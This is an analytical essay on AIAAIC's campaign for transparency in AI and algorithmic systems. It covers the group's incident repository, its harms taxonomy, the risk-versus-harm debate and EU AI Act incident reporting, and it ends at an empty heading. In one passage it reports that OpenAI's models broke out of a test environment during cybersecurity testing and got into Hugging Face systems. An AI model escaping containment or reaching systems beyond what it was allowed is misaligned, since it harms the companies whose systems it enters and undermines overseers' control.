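# AIAAIC's advocacy for transparency in AI and algorithmic systems

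## What AIAAIC is and what it asks for

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a small, independent initiative in the United Kingdom that documents what goes wrong with artificial intelligence, algorithms and automation, and argues for more openness from the organisations behind these systems. Charlie Pownall, a communications and reputation adviser, founded it in 2019, according to a note by Jeremy Singer-Vine that the website beSpacific reposted. Its main product is the AIAAIC Repository, a public catalogue of incidents that it compiles largely from press reports. "Automation" was probably added to the name later, because the AI Incident Database's *Related Work* lists Pownall's project among similar ones under a title without the word.

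### From reputational risk to public interest

Pownall started the project in June 2019 as a private, professional effort to understand the reputational risks of AI, according to *AIAAIC Repository*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. In *AI reputational risk management*, a note of 28 March 2020, Pownall (2020) wrote that the AI industry was making some headway on ethics, that risk managers were looking at AI as a risk, and that public relations people were looking at it as a communications matter. But he found little on the reputational threats themselves or on how to manage them once an incident or crisis had begun. He expected those threats to grow as more organisations adopted AI and public opinion settled. He was collecting examples of controversies for a first report, which a quantitative study and a white paper might follow, and he invited contributions.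 Because such events are sensitive, he wanted only material that was fair, accurate and supportable.

That note would mainly interest a company that fears a scandal, or the adviser it would call. In it, Pownall did not ask anyone to be more open. By August 2021 the collection had become a free library of more than 700 events, and AIAAIC was presenting it as a way to argue for transparency. The OECD entry describes the project as an open, public interest initiative, independent of government and industry.

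AIAAIC kept its earlier purpose alongside the new one. Its 2021 statement said that the repository's users included several well-known multinationals and that its uses included incident response and crisis plans. The same records therefore serve both people who want to expose a company's conduct and people whose job is to limit the damage. These uses are compatible, but they set AIAAIC apart from a campaign group that grew out of, for example, civil liberties work.

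### Transparency, disclosure and accountability

Ordinary usage blurs these three terms, and the argument depends on keeping them apart. Take a woman who applies to her bank for a loan and receives a refusal within seconds. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. The software company that built the scoring system and sold it to the bank is the developer. (A bank that wrote its own would be both.)

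Disclosure means releasing particular information, whether by choice or under a legal duty. If the refusal letter states that an automated system scored the application, the bank has disclosed something. Transparency is broader and requires that outsiders have usable information about a system's existence, purpose, workings, effects and governance (who is in charge of it and under what rules). The applicant would learn that the system estimates how likely she is to default, that it drew on her credit file, that one unpaid phone bill weighed heavily against her, and that a particular team can review the result. A bank could disclose a great deal without being transparent, for instance by publishing a long technical manual that no applicant could connect to her own case.

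Accountability means having to answer for one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. It is hard to hold a bank to account for a decision one cannot examine, but transparency alone is not enough. Suppose the unpaid bill belonged to a previous tenant at her address. A transparent system lets her find the mistake but does not oblige the bank to correct it. For that she needs an ombudsman, a regulator or a court with some power over the bank.

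### The diagnosis in the 2021 statement

AIAAIC set out its position in *Getting to grips with AI black boxes*, a short article published on 10 August 2021 in *Influence*, the magazine of Britain's Chartered Institute of Public Relations. It opens by complaining about the many principles and frameworks for ethical AI that existed at the time. AIAAIC thought these were proving awkward in practice, partly because an organisation can so easily hide a system's purpose, nature and inner workings.

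As a result, users, auditors, regulators and legislators often have little idea how a system works, or what it does to people, until it goes wrong or somebody exposes it. AIAAIC listed the ways this information comes out: researchers, employee leaks or backlashes, white-hat hackers (security specialists who look for weaknesses to report them), malicious data breaches, freedom of information requests, public inquiries, and litigation.

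These ways of finding out about a system are haphazard. A leak depends on an employee willing to take the risk, and a data breach depends on a criminal. Freedom of information law in the UK covers public authorities, so the loan applicant could not use it to get information from a private bank. A lawsuit needs a claimant who already suspects something. Most of these routes also become available only after the system has been making decisions for some time, so the people who bear the first errors are the least likely to know about them.

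AIAAIC gave no figures for how often outsiders learn of systems in these ways rather than by being told. Its own collection could not supply them, because a catalogue built from press reports contains the systems that drew bad press and omits those whose owners explained them properly from the start. AIAAIC also looks for cases that fit its diagnosis. On its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, which was in use in November 2025, it says it is particularly interested in incidents that did demonstrable harm or in which real or perceived opacity fed a backlash. The diagnosis is therefore well supported as an account of the way many known controversies came to light, but it is only plausible, and unmeasured, as a claim about AI systems in general.

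In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid et al., 2024), Pownall and 15 co-authors argued that without legislation and reporting standards, developers and deployers have little incentive to acknowledge problems publicly, because an admission can increase their strategic, reputational, operational, financial or legal exposure. They added that users who want to report a fault often face channels that are hard to find and cumbersome to use, and that companies have similar reasons to keep the complaints they receive private.

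The same paper mentions a second source of opacity, unrelated to motive. Some systems, notably deep neural networks (which learn their behaviour from data rather than following rules written by programmers), are hard to explain even when their developers want to explain them. A duty to disclose would cover information that companies withhold, but it would not by itself produce an explanation that nobody has.

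### What the four demands would require

AIAAIC believes everyone should know when they are using an AI or algorithmic system, or when one is assessing, nudging, instructing or coercing them. It also believes people should understand how the system works, appreciate its impact, and be able to make informed decisions based on "clear, accurate, concise and timely information". AIAAIC did not specify who would have to publish what, so the obligations below are inferences from its wording.

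For people to know that a system is in use, someone has to tell them, and that would mostly be the deployer. The bank would tell applicants, before they apply, that software will score them. The other verbs widen the duty considerably. A shop whose website steers customers towards more expensive products is nudging them, and a delivery firm whose app assigns routes is instructing its drivers, so both would have to disclose this. AIAAIC set no threshold of importance. Taken literally, "everyone" and "algorithmic system" would cover spam filters and satellite navigation. A law on this model would need a rule exempting trivial cases, or people would soon ignore the notices as they ignore cookie banners.

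Understanding how a system works takes more than notice, and here a worked version exists for government decisions. In Public Law Project's *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector AI* (2024), the legal charity proposed that public authorities should have to explain what an automated tool contributed to a decision, including the tasks it performed. The explanation should also tell people that they may ask for more about their own case:

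- how the authority obtained and used the data
- who provided the system, and for what purpose
- how accurate it is, and what the authority did to make sure its results were appropriate
- whether a human oversees it and can intervene

Most of this carries over easily to the bank. But the bank may not know some of it, especially accuracy, unless the developer passes it on, so a duty on deployers alone would leave gaps. Public Law Project also wants a statutory requirement to file reports with the hub of the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the UK government's template for describing such tools publicly. The government had already committed to requiring all its departments to use the standard. Unlike a letter to one applicant, a public register lets a journalist or regulator examine a system without first finding someone it has hurt.

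Impact is the most demanding of the four, because the information may not exist until someone collects it. An applicant cannot tell from her own refusal whether the system turns down people from her neighbourhood twice as often as others with similar incomes. The bank would have to measure refusal and error rates across groups, track complaints and successful appeals, and publish the results along with any serious failures. These figures are also the most likely to embarrass the bank, so the incentives against publication that Abercrombie and colleagues described are strongest here.

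The last demand sets a standard of quality for the other three. Timely information reaches the applicant while she can still act on it, before she applies or at least before the appeal period ends. She will read information that is clear and concise. Accuracy can conflict with concision, since a faithful account of a complicated model is seldom short, so a sensible deployer would probably publish a brief explanation for applicants and a fuller one for auditors. The idea of an informed decision poses a harder problem. The loan applicant can go to another bank, but a person whose welfare claim goes through an automated check has no alternative, so good information is useful to her mainly if it helps her challenge the result.

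In its 2021 demands, AIAAIC described what people should know and be able to decide, but it did not ask for accountability. It named no regulator or penalty and did not call for a law.

### What openness costs a company

The 2021 statement mentions none of the drawbacks of openness for the companies that practise it. A developer that explains its system may give away intellectual property or a competitive advantage. A bank that promises explanations raises its customers' expectations, and one that admits a fault may damage its reputation.

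Some of these drawbacks count more against AIAAIC's demands than others. Intellectual property and competitive advantage are real concerns for a developer whose product is the scoring formula, but a refused applicant needs only the main reasons for the decision, which reveal far less than the formula. The bank can also give notice and publish refusal rates without revealing anything a rival could copy. Raised expectations are a reason to promise carefully, because a bank that advertises explanations and then sends boilerplate will annoy people more than one that never offered any.

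Reputational risk is the difficult obstacle to disclosure. A bank that reports its own failure gets the headline, while a competitor that stays quiet about the same failure does not. Urging banks to be open is unlikely to change that, but a general legal duty might, because it would put every bank in the same position. Abercrombie and colleagues imply this when they link the lack of incentive to the lack of legislation and reporting standards. They also suggest that secrecy itself harms companies, because the "information vacuum" around harm has likely contributed to public scepticism about AI. This argument is the more likely to persuade a communications director, but it is the weaker of the two. The survey evidence they offer shows that people are worried, but not that they worry because companies keep quiet. Fuller reporting of failures could just as easily make them worry more, at least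 at first.

### The forms the advocacy takes

AIAAIC's documented advocacy consists of published arguments, research and volunteer work. It includes no open letters or responses to government consultations, which groups that want to change the law usually write. In the 2021 statement, AIAAIC invited volunteers to add to the repository, research trends and best practice in technology transparency, and make the case to "opinion-formers and decision-makers". There is no record of whom the volunteers approached or what resulted.

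For the 2024 paper, more than 25 volunteers answered an open call from June 2023 onwards. They took part in a personal capacity, met at least once every two weeks and decided by rough consensus. The group took no financial support from companies or governments because, Abercrombie and colleagues wrote, money from big technology firms can bias research in favour of the technology, and digital rights organisations may have the same conflict of interest. They acknowledged that working this way had taken hundreds of person-hours and might not be sustainable.

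AIAAIC mostly follows its own advice about openness. Anyone may copy, adapt and redistribute the repository's data under its terms. By July 2024, however, AIAAIC had limited access to its impact data and topic collections to what it called premium members, although it described their access as free.

Its position has also hardened since 2021. In March 2025, Pownall and Maki Kanayama, a privacy lawyer who contributes to AIAAIC, wrote an opinion article titled *Risks vs. Harms*. This time they appealed to policymakers, urging them to prioritize laws that mandate transparency in AI decision-making and enforce accountability in high-impact sectors, including finance, healthcare and criminal justice.

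## The argument that talk of risk hides present harm

Pownall and Kanayama begin their March 2025 article by arguing that people who write about AI confuse risk, which concerns the future, with harm, which concerns the past. They think this confusion can lead to misguided laws and helps companies avoid answering for damage their systems have already done.

### Risk, harm and hazard

Pownall and Kanayama define risks as negative impacts that "will occur" and harms as damage or loss that has already occurred. Their definition of risk is wrong by the usual standard, such as that of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A bank whose scoring software might confuse an applicant with a previous tenant runs a risk even if the mistake never happens. "Will occur" was probably imprecise wording, because they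 later accuse companies of presenting problems as speculative, which makes sense only if a risk might not lead to harm.

The OECD's *AI Incidents*, an overview of its work on reporting, distinguishes incidents from hazards. Under the OECD's definitions, an incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and a hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. If the bank's staff find the tenant mix-up in a test before any letters go out, they have found a hazard. If the applicant receives a wrongful refusal, that is an incident, and the chance that the same thing will happen to the next applicant is a risk. One faulty system can produce all three. The terms therefore describe the stage a problem has reached, whatever its subject, so biased lending can be a risk and a rogue AI can do harm.

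Pownall and Kanayama give four examples of confusion, from research AIAAIC did on selected taxonomies (classification schemes) of harm and risk. By their account:

- A Microsoft taxonomy classifies "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm.
- A 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell on societal-scale risks lists security breaches as a harm, beside monetary loss and reputational damage.
- A Google DeepMind paper on the risks of large language models uses "risk" and "harm" interchangeably.
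- The International AI Safety Report, which a group of experts wrote for the Paris AI Action Summit, described AIAAIC's own taxonomy of harms as a taxonomy of hazards.

The Microsoft example is sound, since a missing fail-safe hurts nobody until something else goes wrong. Security breaches are an arguable example, because a patient loses her privacy when a stranger reads her medical records, even if the stranger never misuses them. The mistake about AIAAIC's taxonomy is plain under the OECD's definitions too.

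But these examples suggest carelessness more than evasion. Microsoft, on this account, used the word "harm" for something that had not yet hurt anyone, while a company trying to play down damage would do the opposite. The clearest case of describing harm as something milder came from a group of experts. Pownall and Kanayama also write that industry and academia regularly misunderstand the two terms, but they do not say how many taxonomies AIAAIC examined or how many got them wrong.

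### What a company gains by speaking of risk

Three of their four explanations for the confusion don't assume bad faith. One is that jurisdictions, industries and regulators use different definitions. Even the AI Act and the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST differ, although both start from risk. Another is that the terms span physical, psychological, environmental and economic matters, and people use "AI safety", "AI ethics" and "AI governance" interchangeably. The third is hype, because headlines about superintelligence wiping out humanity attract more readers than headlines about biased hiring software, and some researchers prefer superintelligence risks because they can apply control theory and game theory to them.

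The remaining explanation is that companies avoid the word "harm". Pownall and Kanayama argue that a company can draw attention away from real damage by presenting concerns about AI as speculative risks or hazards. It can then take part in public discussions of AI safety without committing to concrete changes.

They do not explain why the word would have this effect, but one plausible reason is that a company that admits a harm invites a claim, since a harm has a victim, a date and usually somebody who caused it. If the bank announces that its scoring model carries a risk of unfair outcomes, it admits no harm and can respond with a policy and a committee. But all 300 people it refused last year because of other people's debts will want a new decision if it announces those refusals, and the regulator will ask why nobody noticed.

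Talk of risk can also make a company easier to hold to account. Rules meant to prevent harm have to refer to harm that has not yet happened. A company that has described a danger in writing will also find it harder to claim later that nobody could have foreseen it. So the bank's statement about risk misleads people mainly if the bank offers it in place of its refusal figures. That is a good reason to require the figures, but a weaker reason to restrict use of the word "risk".

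Pownall and Kanayama offer no evidence about corporate motives. They quote no executive, cite no internal document, and describe no case where a company answered a complaint about actual damage by talking about risk. They write only that business "may" shift the discussion toward existential risks. The word "risk" plausibly gives companies an escape, but whether they choose it for that purpose is a guess.

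*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) searched more systematically for such evidence and found little. It reconstructed the argument that talk of human extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. One premise of that argument is that AI corporations steer public discussion towards future risks. Against this premise, the paper cited Google, whose chief executive called the biased and historically inaccurate output of its Gemini image generator "unacceptable" in February 2024 and took the feature offline. It also cited whistleblowers who alleged that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. The paper suggested that OpenAI was trying to limit discussion of every kind of harm. It added that frightening people about extinction would be a risky way to avoid regulation.

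Two press stories cannot settle the matter, and Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Google was also responding to a failure that the public could see, so we can learn little from its response about failures that nobody outside a company has found. The OpenAI allegation fits AIAAIC's 2021 complaint about concealment better than its 2025 complaint about language, because a company that can keep a problem quiet does not need a euphemism for it. Swoboda and colleagues do partly agree with Pownall and Kanayama about terminology, having found that both critics and proponents of the existential risk argument use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" loosely.

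### Whether distant dangers crowd out present ones

Pownall and Kanayama also claim that existential risks have pushed everyday harms aside in the debate over regulation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a version of this claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

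Participants read five news headlines with their opening lines, which presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of immediate problems, or beneficial, depending on the group. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what each group read would differ only in content. Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

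As expected, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed after people read the catastrophe headlines. The p-values account for the large number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

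| Rating of immediate harms | First result | Result in June |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 in February (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 in May (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 in May (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Only the May result for impact points towards distraction, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold. The drop did not recur in June, when the study was larger and participants rated every statement rather than one per category. The May result is a reason for some caution about the paper's title, but the experiments as a whole give little support to the idea that catastrophe headlines make readers care less about present harm. In June, every group also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Hoes put the conclusion modestly in the University of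 Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

These experiments do not test much of the 2025 article's argument. They measured opinions after a handful of headlines, so they cannot show the effect of years of such coverage. They also studied the public, whereas Pownall and Kanayama were mostly concerned with companies and governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi also varied the subject of the headlines, but not whether they spoke of "risk" or "harm". A direct test of AIAAIC's claim would show people two versions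 of the same company statement, one in the language of risk and one in the language of harm, and ask how much they blame the company. Nobody has yet done this, though it would not be hard.

There is less evidence about lawmakers. Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one that focused on catastrophic risk. He is only one governor, but his record is the opposite of what one would expect from the article. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist, since a person who fears extinction may see little use in removing bias from training data.

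Talk of extinction may not distract the public much from present harm. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications groups, argue that messages about existential risk have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners against extreme risks have their own reasons to publicise the kind of harm AIAAIC records.

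Since the article appeared, loss of control has also stopped being a purely speculative risk. Pownall and Kanayama contrasted discriminatory hiring software with the prospect of AI becoming "an autonomous rogue entity". *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment while the company was testing their cybersecurity skills in-house, and got into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was far from a threat to humanity, but it had a real victim. Pownall and Kanayama's position allows for such cases, because they support long-term research on existential risks as long as it does not overshadow urgent concerns, and they want governments to deal with present harms while preparing for future ones.

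### The demands and the law

Besides the laws on transparency and accountability, Pownall and Kanayama want laws that protect people from automated discrimination. They want developers and deployers to audit their systems for bias, make decisions explainable, and try to limit misinformation and job losses from automation. They also call for independent bodies to monitor AI harms in real time.

This is a firmer programme than the one in AIAAIC's 2021 statement, but it has gaps. Pownall and Kanayama present audits and explanations as business responsibilities but do not say the law should require them. They also do not ask companies to publish the audits or to report incidents, though a monitoring body would need incident reports. The OECD already tracks incidents in real time from press coverage, but it believes the incidents in the media and academic publications are probably a small subset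 of the total.

The AI Act does include a duty to report incidents, but the reports go to officials rather than the public. Under Article 73, providers (roughly, developers) of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). For some systems, the report goes instead to the AI Office, the Commission's own regulator, under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The AI Office must publish its decisions when it finds a violation or accepts binding commitments, so outsiders will learn of some cases once an investigation ends. None of this reporting is compulsory yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment,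 and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same dates for incident reports in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. Separate rules cover the most powerful general-purpose models, yet in November 2026 the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

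One public duty survived in a weaker form. A provider may exempt a system in a high-risk area from the high-risk rules if it decides that the system poses no significant risk, but Article 49(2) obliges it to register that decision in a public database. The Commission proposed to delete this duty, which it estimated would save an average of €100 per company. CADE's *Open letter urges EU lawmakers to retain AI Act transparency safeguard* records that more than 50 organisations and experts objected. Legislators kept the registration but shortened the entry. Companies no longer have to state publicly why they exempted a system or in which member states they sell it, according to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by digital rights groups. They must still document their reasoning, and national authorities can ask to see it. A journalist who finds an exemption in the database will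 have to get the reason from the company or from an authority that has requested it.

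## How the repository and the harms taxonomy support the case

Until the law requires companies to publish more, AIAAIC depends on what journalists, researchers and courts find out. It collects their findings in its repository and has helped develop a taxonomy to classify the harms they describe. AIAAIC hopes companies will become more open once anyone can look up their failures.

### How a record might lead to disclosure

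*When Artificial Intelligence Fails* (Rodrigues, Resseguier and Santiago, 2023) gives the fullest account of this reasoning. In the loan example, the process starts when a newspaper discovers that the bank's software refused people because of other people's debts. AIAAIC adds an entry that names the bank and the developer. Campaigners, officials and other journalists read it and ask questions, and the bank publishes an explanation or corrects the software. Rodrigues and colleagues expected this pressure to grow as more people learned about the databases and used them.

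They also described a slower route, through public awareness. People who have never heard of such a mistake have no reason to suspect one in their own case, so they don't ask anyone to answer for it. Campaign groups could use the records to bring together people with similar complaints, and a legal clinic could search them for victims to represent in a class action.

In this example the newspaper has already told the public, so the repository can only preserve the story and let people compare it with similar ones. Readers soon forget a story about one bank, but an official who finds five similar entries about different lenders has a reason to question the whole industry, or the developer that supplied all five lenders.

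Rodrigues and colleagues compared four databases: AIAAIC's, the AI Incident Database, the AI Incident Tracker and Where in the World Is AI. They interviewed people connected with each database in June and July 2021, assessed the databases' strengths and weaknesses, and updated their account until November 2023. They did not interview the companies named in the records or follow any incident to see whether the company responded. It is reasonable to expect the pressure they describe, but their study did not test for it. Later citations can make the claim look better established than it is. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) repeats that public databases put pressure on AI providers, citing Rodrigues and colleagues and an earlier paper by the AI Incident Database's founder.

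Rodrigues and colleagues were cautious about how much exposure can achieve. They quoted the political scientist Daniel Naurin, who wrote that accountability involves "paying the price" for one's actions, so misconduct should bring a sanction as well as publicity. The bank could read its own entry and do nothing, unless the entry also reached a regulator, a lawyer or enough customers to impose a sanction.

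### What goes into the repository

AIAAIC detects, assesses, classifies and summarises each case, and the managing editor approves the entry before it is published. AIAAIC looks for cases through Google Alerts, news feeds and newsletters, and members of the public can also submit them. Rodrigues and colleagues reported that AIAAIC required coverage by mainstream media it trusted, such as Reuters or the *Financial Times*, and did not accept coverage in the technical press alone. AIAAIC keeps unclear cases on a separate page until it has assessed them.

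AIAAIC requires a real name and an email address on its submission form, and promises to treat reports in strict confidence. It also requires links to trusted news, research, investigations or audits. An employee who has evidence of a fault but no published source would have to go to a journalist first.

A company that objects to an entry can email AIAAIC. The managing editor assesses the complaint, and AIAAIC publishes the decision on its website. None of the four databases had a detailed procedure for contesting an entry.

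AIAAIC invites cases of opacity and gives transparency as its first example when it asks what issue a case concerns. Its published entries have also had a transparency field. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, compared AIAAIC's data fields with those of the AI Incident Database and found no equivalent there. Other AIAAIC fields cover the country, sector, deployer, developer, technology, purpose and harm. On an older page, quoted in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, AIAAIC told users that they could filter the spreadsheet by type of transparency. A campaigner could use these filters to find, for example, every case in finance where people complained of secrecy.

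The repository's fields may have changed since. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) lists fields for ethical issues, consequences and responses, but no separate one for transparency, which AIAAIC may have merged into ethical issues. The responses field may be more useful, since it could show what companies did after an incident was exposed.

Besides incidents, AIAAIC has collected issues (public concerns without evidence of an incident or recognised harm), systems and faulty datasets. Agarwal and Nene objected to some entries, arguing that smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre and waste from a Microsoft data centre were not AI incidents because no AI application had caused them. Both entries fit AIAAIC's broader interest in controversies and environmental damage. But a company that wants to dismiss a total taken from the repository can cite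 such entries to argue that part of the total has nothing to do with how AI behaves.

The repository has grown steadily. In November 2023 it held almost 1,200 entries, which drew on more than 8,100 reports. Agarwal and Nene counted 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024. Popchanovska and colleagues gave the latest figure, "over 2,000" incidents, in March 2026. For comparison, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists 1,460 incidents for the AI Incident Database and 14,530 incidents and hazards for the OECD's monitor, which uses language models to sort news stories.

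Researchers were still using AIAAIC's data in autumn 2026. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged a copy dated 8 September with the AI Incident Database to produce a set of 2,872 separate incidents since 2016. Given the size of the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC probably contributed about a thousand or more incidents that the other database lacked.

### The harms taxonomy

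By 2024 AIAAIC was finding its collection hard to manage with its old categories, especially as generative AI brought new kinds of harm. Abercrombie and colleagues also thought that existing taxonomies neglected the wider public because they were designed mostly for policymakers, developers and researchers. They reviewed 14 taxonomies and listed the public as the target audience of only one.

The working group first emailed about 50 users of the repository to ask what they needed. It then reviewed other taxonomies and human rights charters, drafted its own taxonomy, and sent the draft to outside experts in fields such as law, economics and misinformation. The resulting taxonomy divides nine types of harm into 69 specific harms, and an incident can involve any number of them. Annotators mark a harm as actual if public sources explicitly state that it happened, and as potential if the sources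 suggest that it is reasonably likely. Pownall and Kanayama's 2025 article used the word "harm" more narrowly, only for damage already done.

This case is invented, because Abercrombie and colleagues do not work through an incident from start to finish. A newspaper reports that a bank's software refused 300 applicants because of debts that belonged to previous tenants at their addresses. One woman lost the flat she was buying. A debt adviser says others probably took more expensive loans elsewhere. The bank won't explain how the software works.

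| Harm type | Some of its specific harms | The invented bank case |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Loss of agency, identity theft, copyright loss | Loss of agency, potential: without reasons, applicants cannot make an informed decision about an appeal |
| Physical | Bodily injury, loss of life, property damage | None |
| Psychological | Addiction, anxiety or depression, trauma | None, because the article mentions no distress |
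| Reputational | Defamation, loss of confidence or trust | Loss of confidence or trust, actual: the bank wrongly treated applicants as bad debtors |
| Financial and business | Opportunity loss, financial loss, monopolisation | Opportunity loss, actual (the flat); financial loss, potential (the dearer loans) |
| Human rights and civil liberties | Discrimination, privacy loss, loss of due process | None, because nothing links the refusals to race, age or another protected characteristic |
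| Societal and cultural | Job losses, stereotyping, information degradation | None |
| Political and economic | Electoral interference, power concentration | None |
| Environmental | Carbon emissions, excessive water consumption, pollution | None |

A second annotator might reasonably disagree about the first row, or mark anxiety as potential. The working group tested for such disagreements. In nine rounds between February and April 2024, its members made more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents from the repository and revised definitions they disagreed on. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. They did not publish the scores. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledged that nobody outside the group had tested the taxonomy, which is a significant gap because the taxonomy is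 meant for the general public.

Researchers have since adapted the harms taxonomy. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) combined it with another taxonomy to classify 499 generative AI incidents from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. They made privacy and security a separate category and added a harm they had not found in earlier work, in which AI-generated material swamps places meant for human work, such as magazines' submission portals.

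In the bank case, the refusal to explain the software does not count as a harm in itself under the taxonomy. The nearest match besides loss of agency is loss of the right to information, which covers only information that public bodies hold. Abercrombie and colleagues separated harms from their causes so that the taxonomy would work for any technology. This is sensible, but it means that the taxonomy alone is not enough to show that secrecy does damage. Someone would also have to compare the harm in each repository entry with its transparency issues.

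The closest existing analysis offers AIAAIC little support. Li and colleagues also coded what had led to the harm in their 499 incidents. They found malicious use in 198 and a lack of transparency about a model's capabilities or limitations in three. Their transparency category covered only what developers tell users, and they looked for the causes closest to the harm. Opacity may more often allow a harm to continue than start it. In the bank's case, the immediate cause is a bad address match, but secrecy could explain why the error affected 300 people.

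### Impartial data and a public cause

In the 2021 interviews, AIAAIC told Rodrigues and colleagues that its goal was to supply impartial data and let people draw their own conclusions. It took no view on how people used the data. It published its demands for transparency only weeks later.

An organisation can campaign and still keep honest records. A road safety charity that wants lower speed limits can count crashes correctly, and outsiders can check its count against police reports. Readers can check most of AIAAIC's entries in the same way, because they link to their sources. Someone who thinks companies already disclose too much could read the article about the bank and agree that the refusals took place.

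The collection as a whole is harder to call impartial, because AIAAIC looks for cases that fit its argument, as its submission form shows. *Where in the World Is AI*, by contrast, recorded 97 helpful uses of AI and 323 harmful ones.

AIAAIC's claim to have no view on how people use the data has become less convincing. Abercrombie and colleagues, who include Pownall, wanted the taxonomy to give more power to civil society organisations. They approvingly described how such groups expose abuses to put pressure on "perceived culprits" and argue for stronger laws.

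Pownall's roles make this worse. As managing editor he approves entries and judges complaints about them, and he has also argued in print that companies use the language of risk to avoid answering for harm. A company with a fair objection might doubt that he would consider it with an open mind. AIAAIC could easily address this by having someone else judge complaints.

The repository's access rules are awkward for a campaign for openness. In its July 2024 spreadsheet, AIAAIC reserved some data for premium members, including each incident's external impacts (on people, society and the environment) and internal impacts (on the reputation, operations, finances and legal position of the organisation involved). Premium membership was free, but members had to provide certain information about themselves. They could also download the full repository, comment on entries and make minor edits.

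Agarwal and Nene still described the harm data as members-only in January 2025, and it is unclear whether it still is. Popchanovska and colleagues list external harms and consequences among the repository's fields in 2026, so some researchers could at least see that these fields existed, but the paper does not mention membership. Registration is a small obstacle compared with a company's refusal to explain its software, but AIAAIC chose to require it for the data that bears most directly on its argument, including any evidence that exposure costs companies money.

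### Harm that the press does not report

According to Sidhu and colleagues, AIAAIC defines an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and that causes or could cause harm. The word "sudden" excludes damage that builds up over months or years. Li and colleagues give the loss of human creativity and critical thinking as an example, since no single event marks it.

Press coverage skews the remaining set of cases. Li and colleagues expect sensational and easily understood cases, such as deepfake impersonations, to be over-represented. Problems that companies discover while designing or testing a product seldom appear. People who use AI at work or university without permission also tend to hide it. Allmendinger and colleagues add that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking organisations.

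The most serious omission for AIAAIC is harm that stays hidden because the system is opaque. A rejected applicant who does not know that software scored her will probably blame her own finances or the bank's staff. She will not complain about an algorithm, so no journalist will hear of it and AIAAIC will have nothing to record. If the bank had told applicants about the software and published its error rates, a reporter could have found the story easily. A secretive bank can have no entries while a more open competitor with the same software has several. The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to which company behaves better, and a law forcing companies to disclose failures would probably make the repository grow even if their systems became safer.

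AIAAIC can fairly argue that its records understate the problem. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* similarly concludes that so much harm goes unreported that incident databases probably give a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, even if they count some incidents twice. But AIAAIC cannot use the repository to estimate how much harm secrecy conceals, because the concealed cases are missing from it.

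Companies could not supply all of them either. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also warn that developers and deployers may be unable to detect harm spread thinly across many people. Companies can disclose only what they know, so a duty to disclose would work better alongside a simple way for people like the loan applicant to report what happened to them.

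## What studies show about incidents and company disclosure

If publicity makes companies more open, they should disclose more about a danger after an incident than before it. Nobody has tested this for AIAAIC's repository alone. In the closest test, Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents from three public databases, including AIAAIC's, with what the companies involved had told their investors.

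### What companies must tell investors

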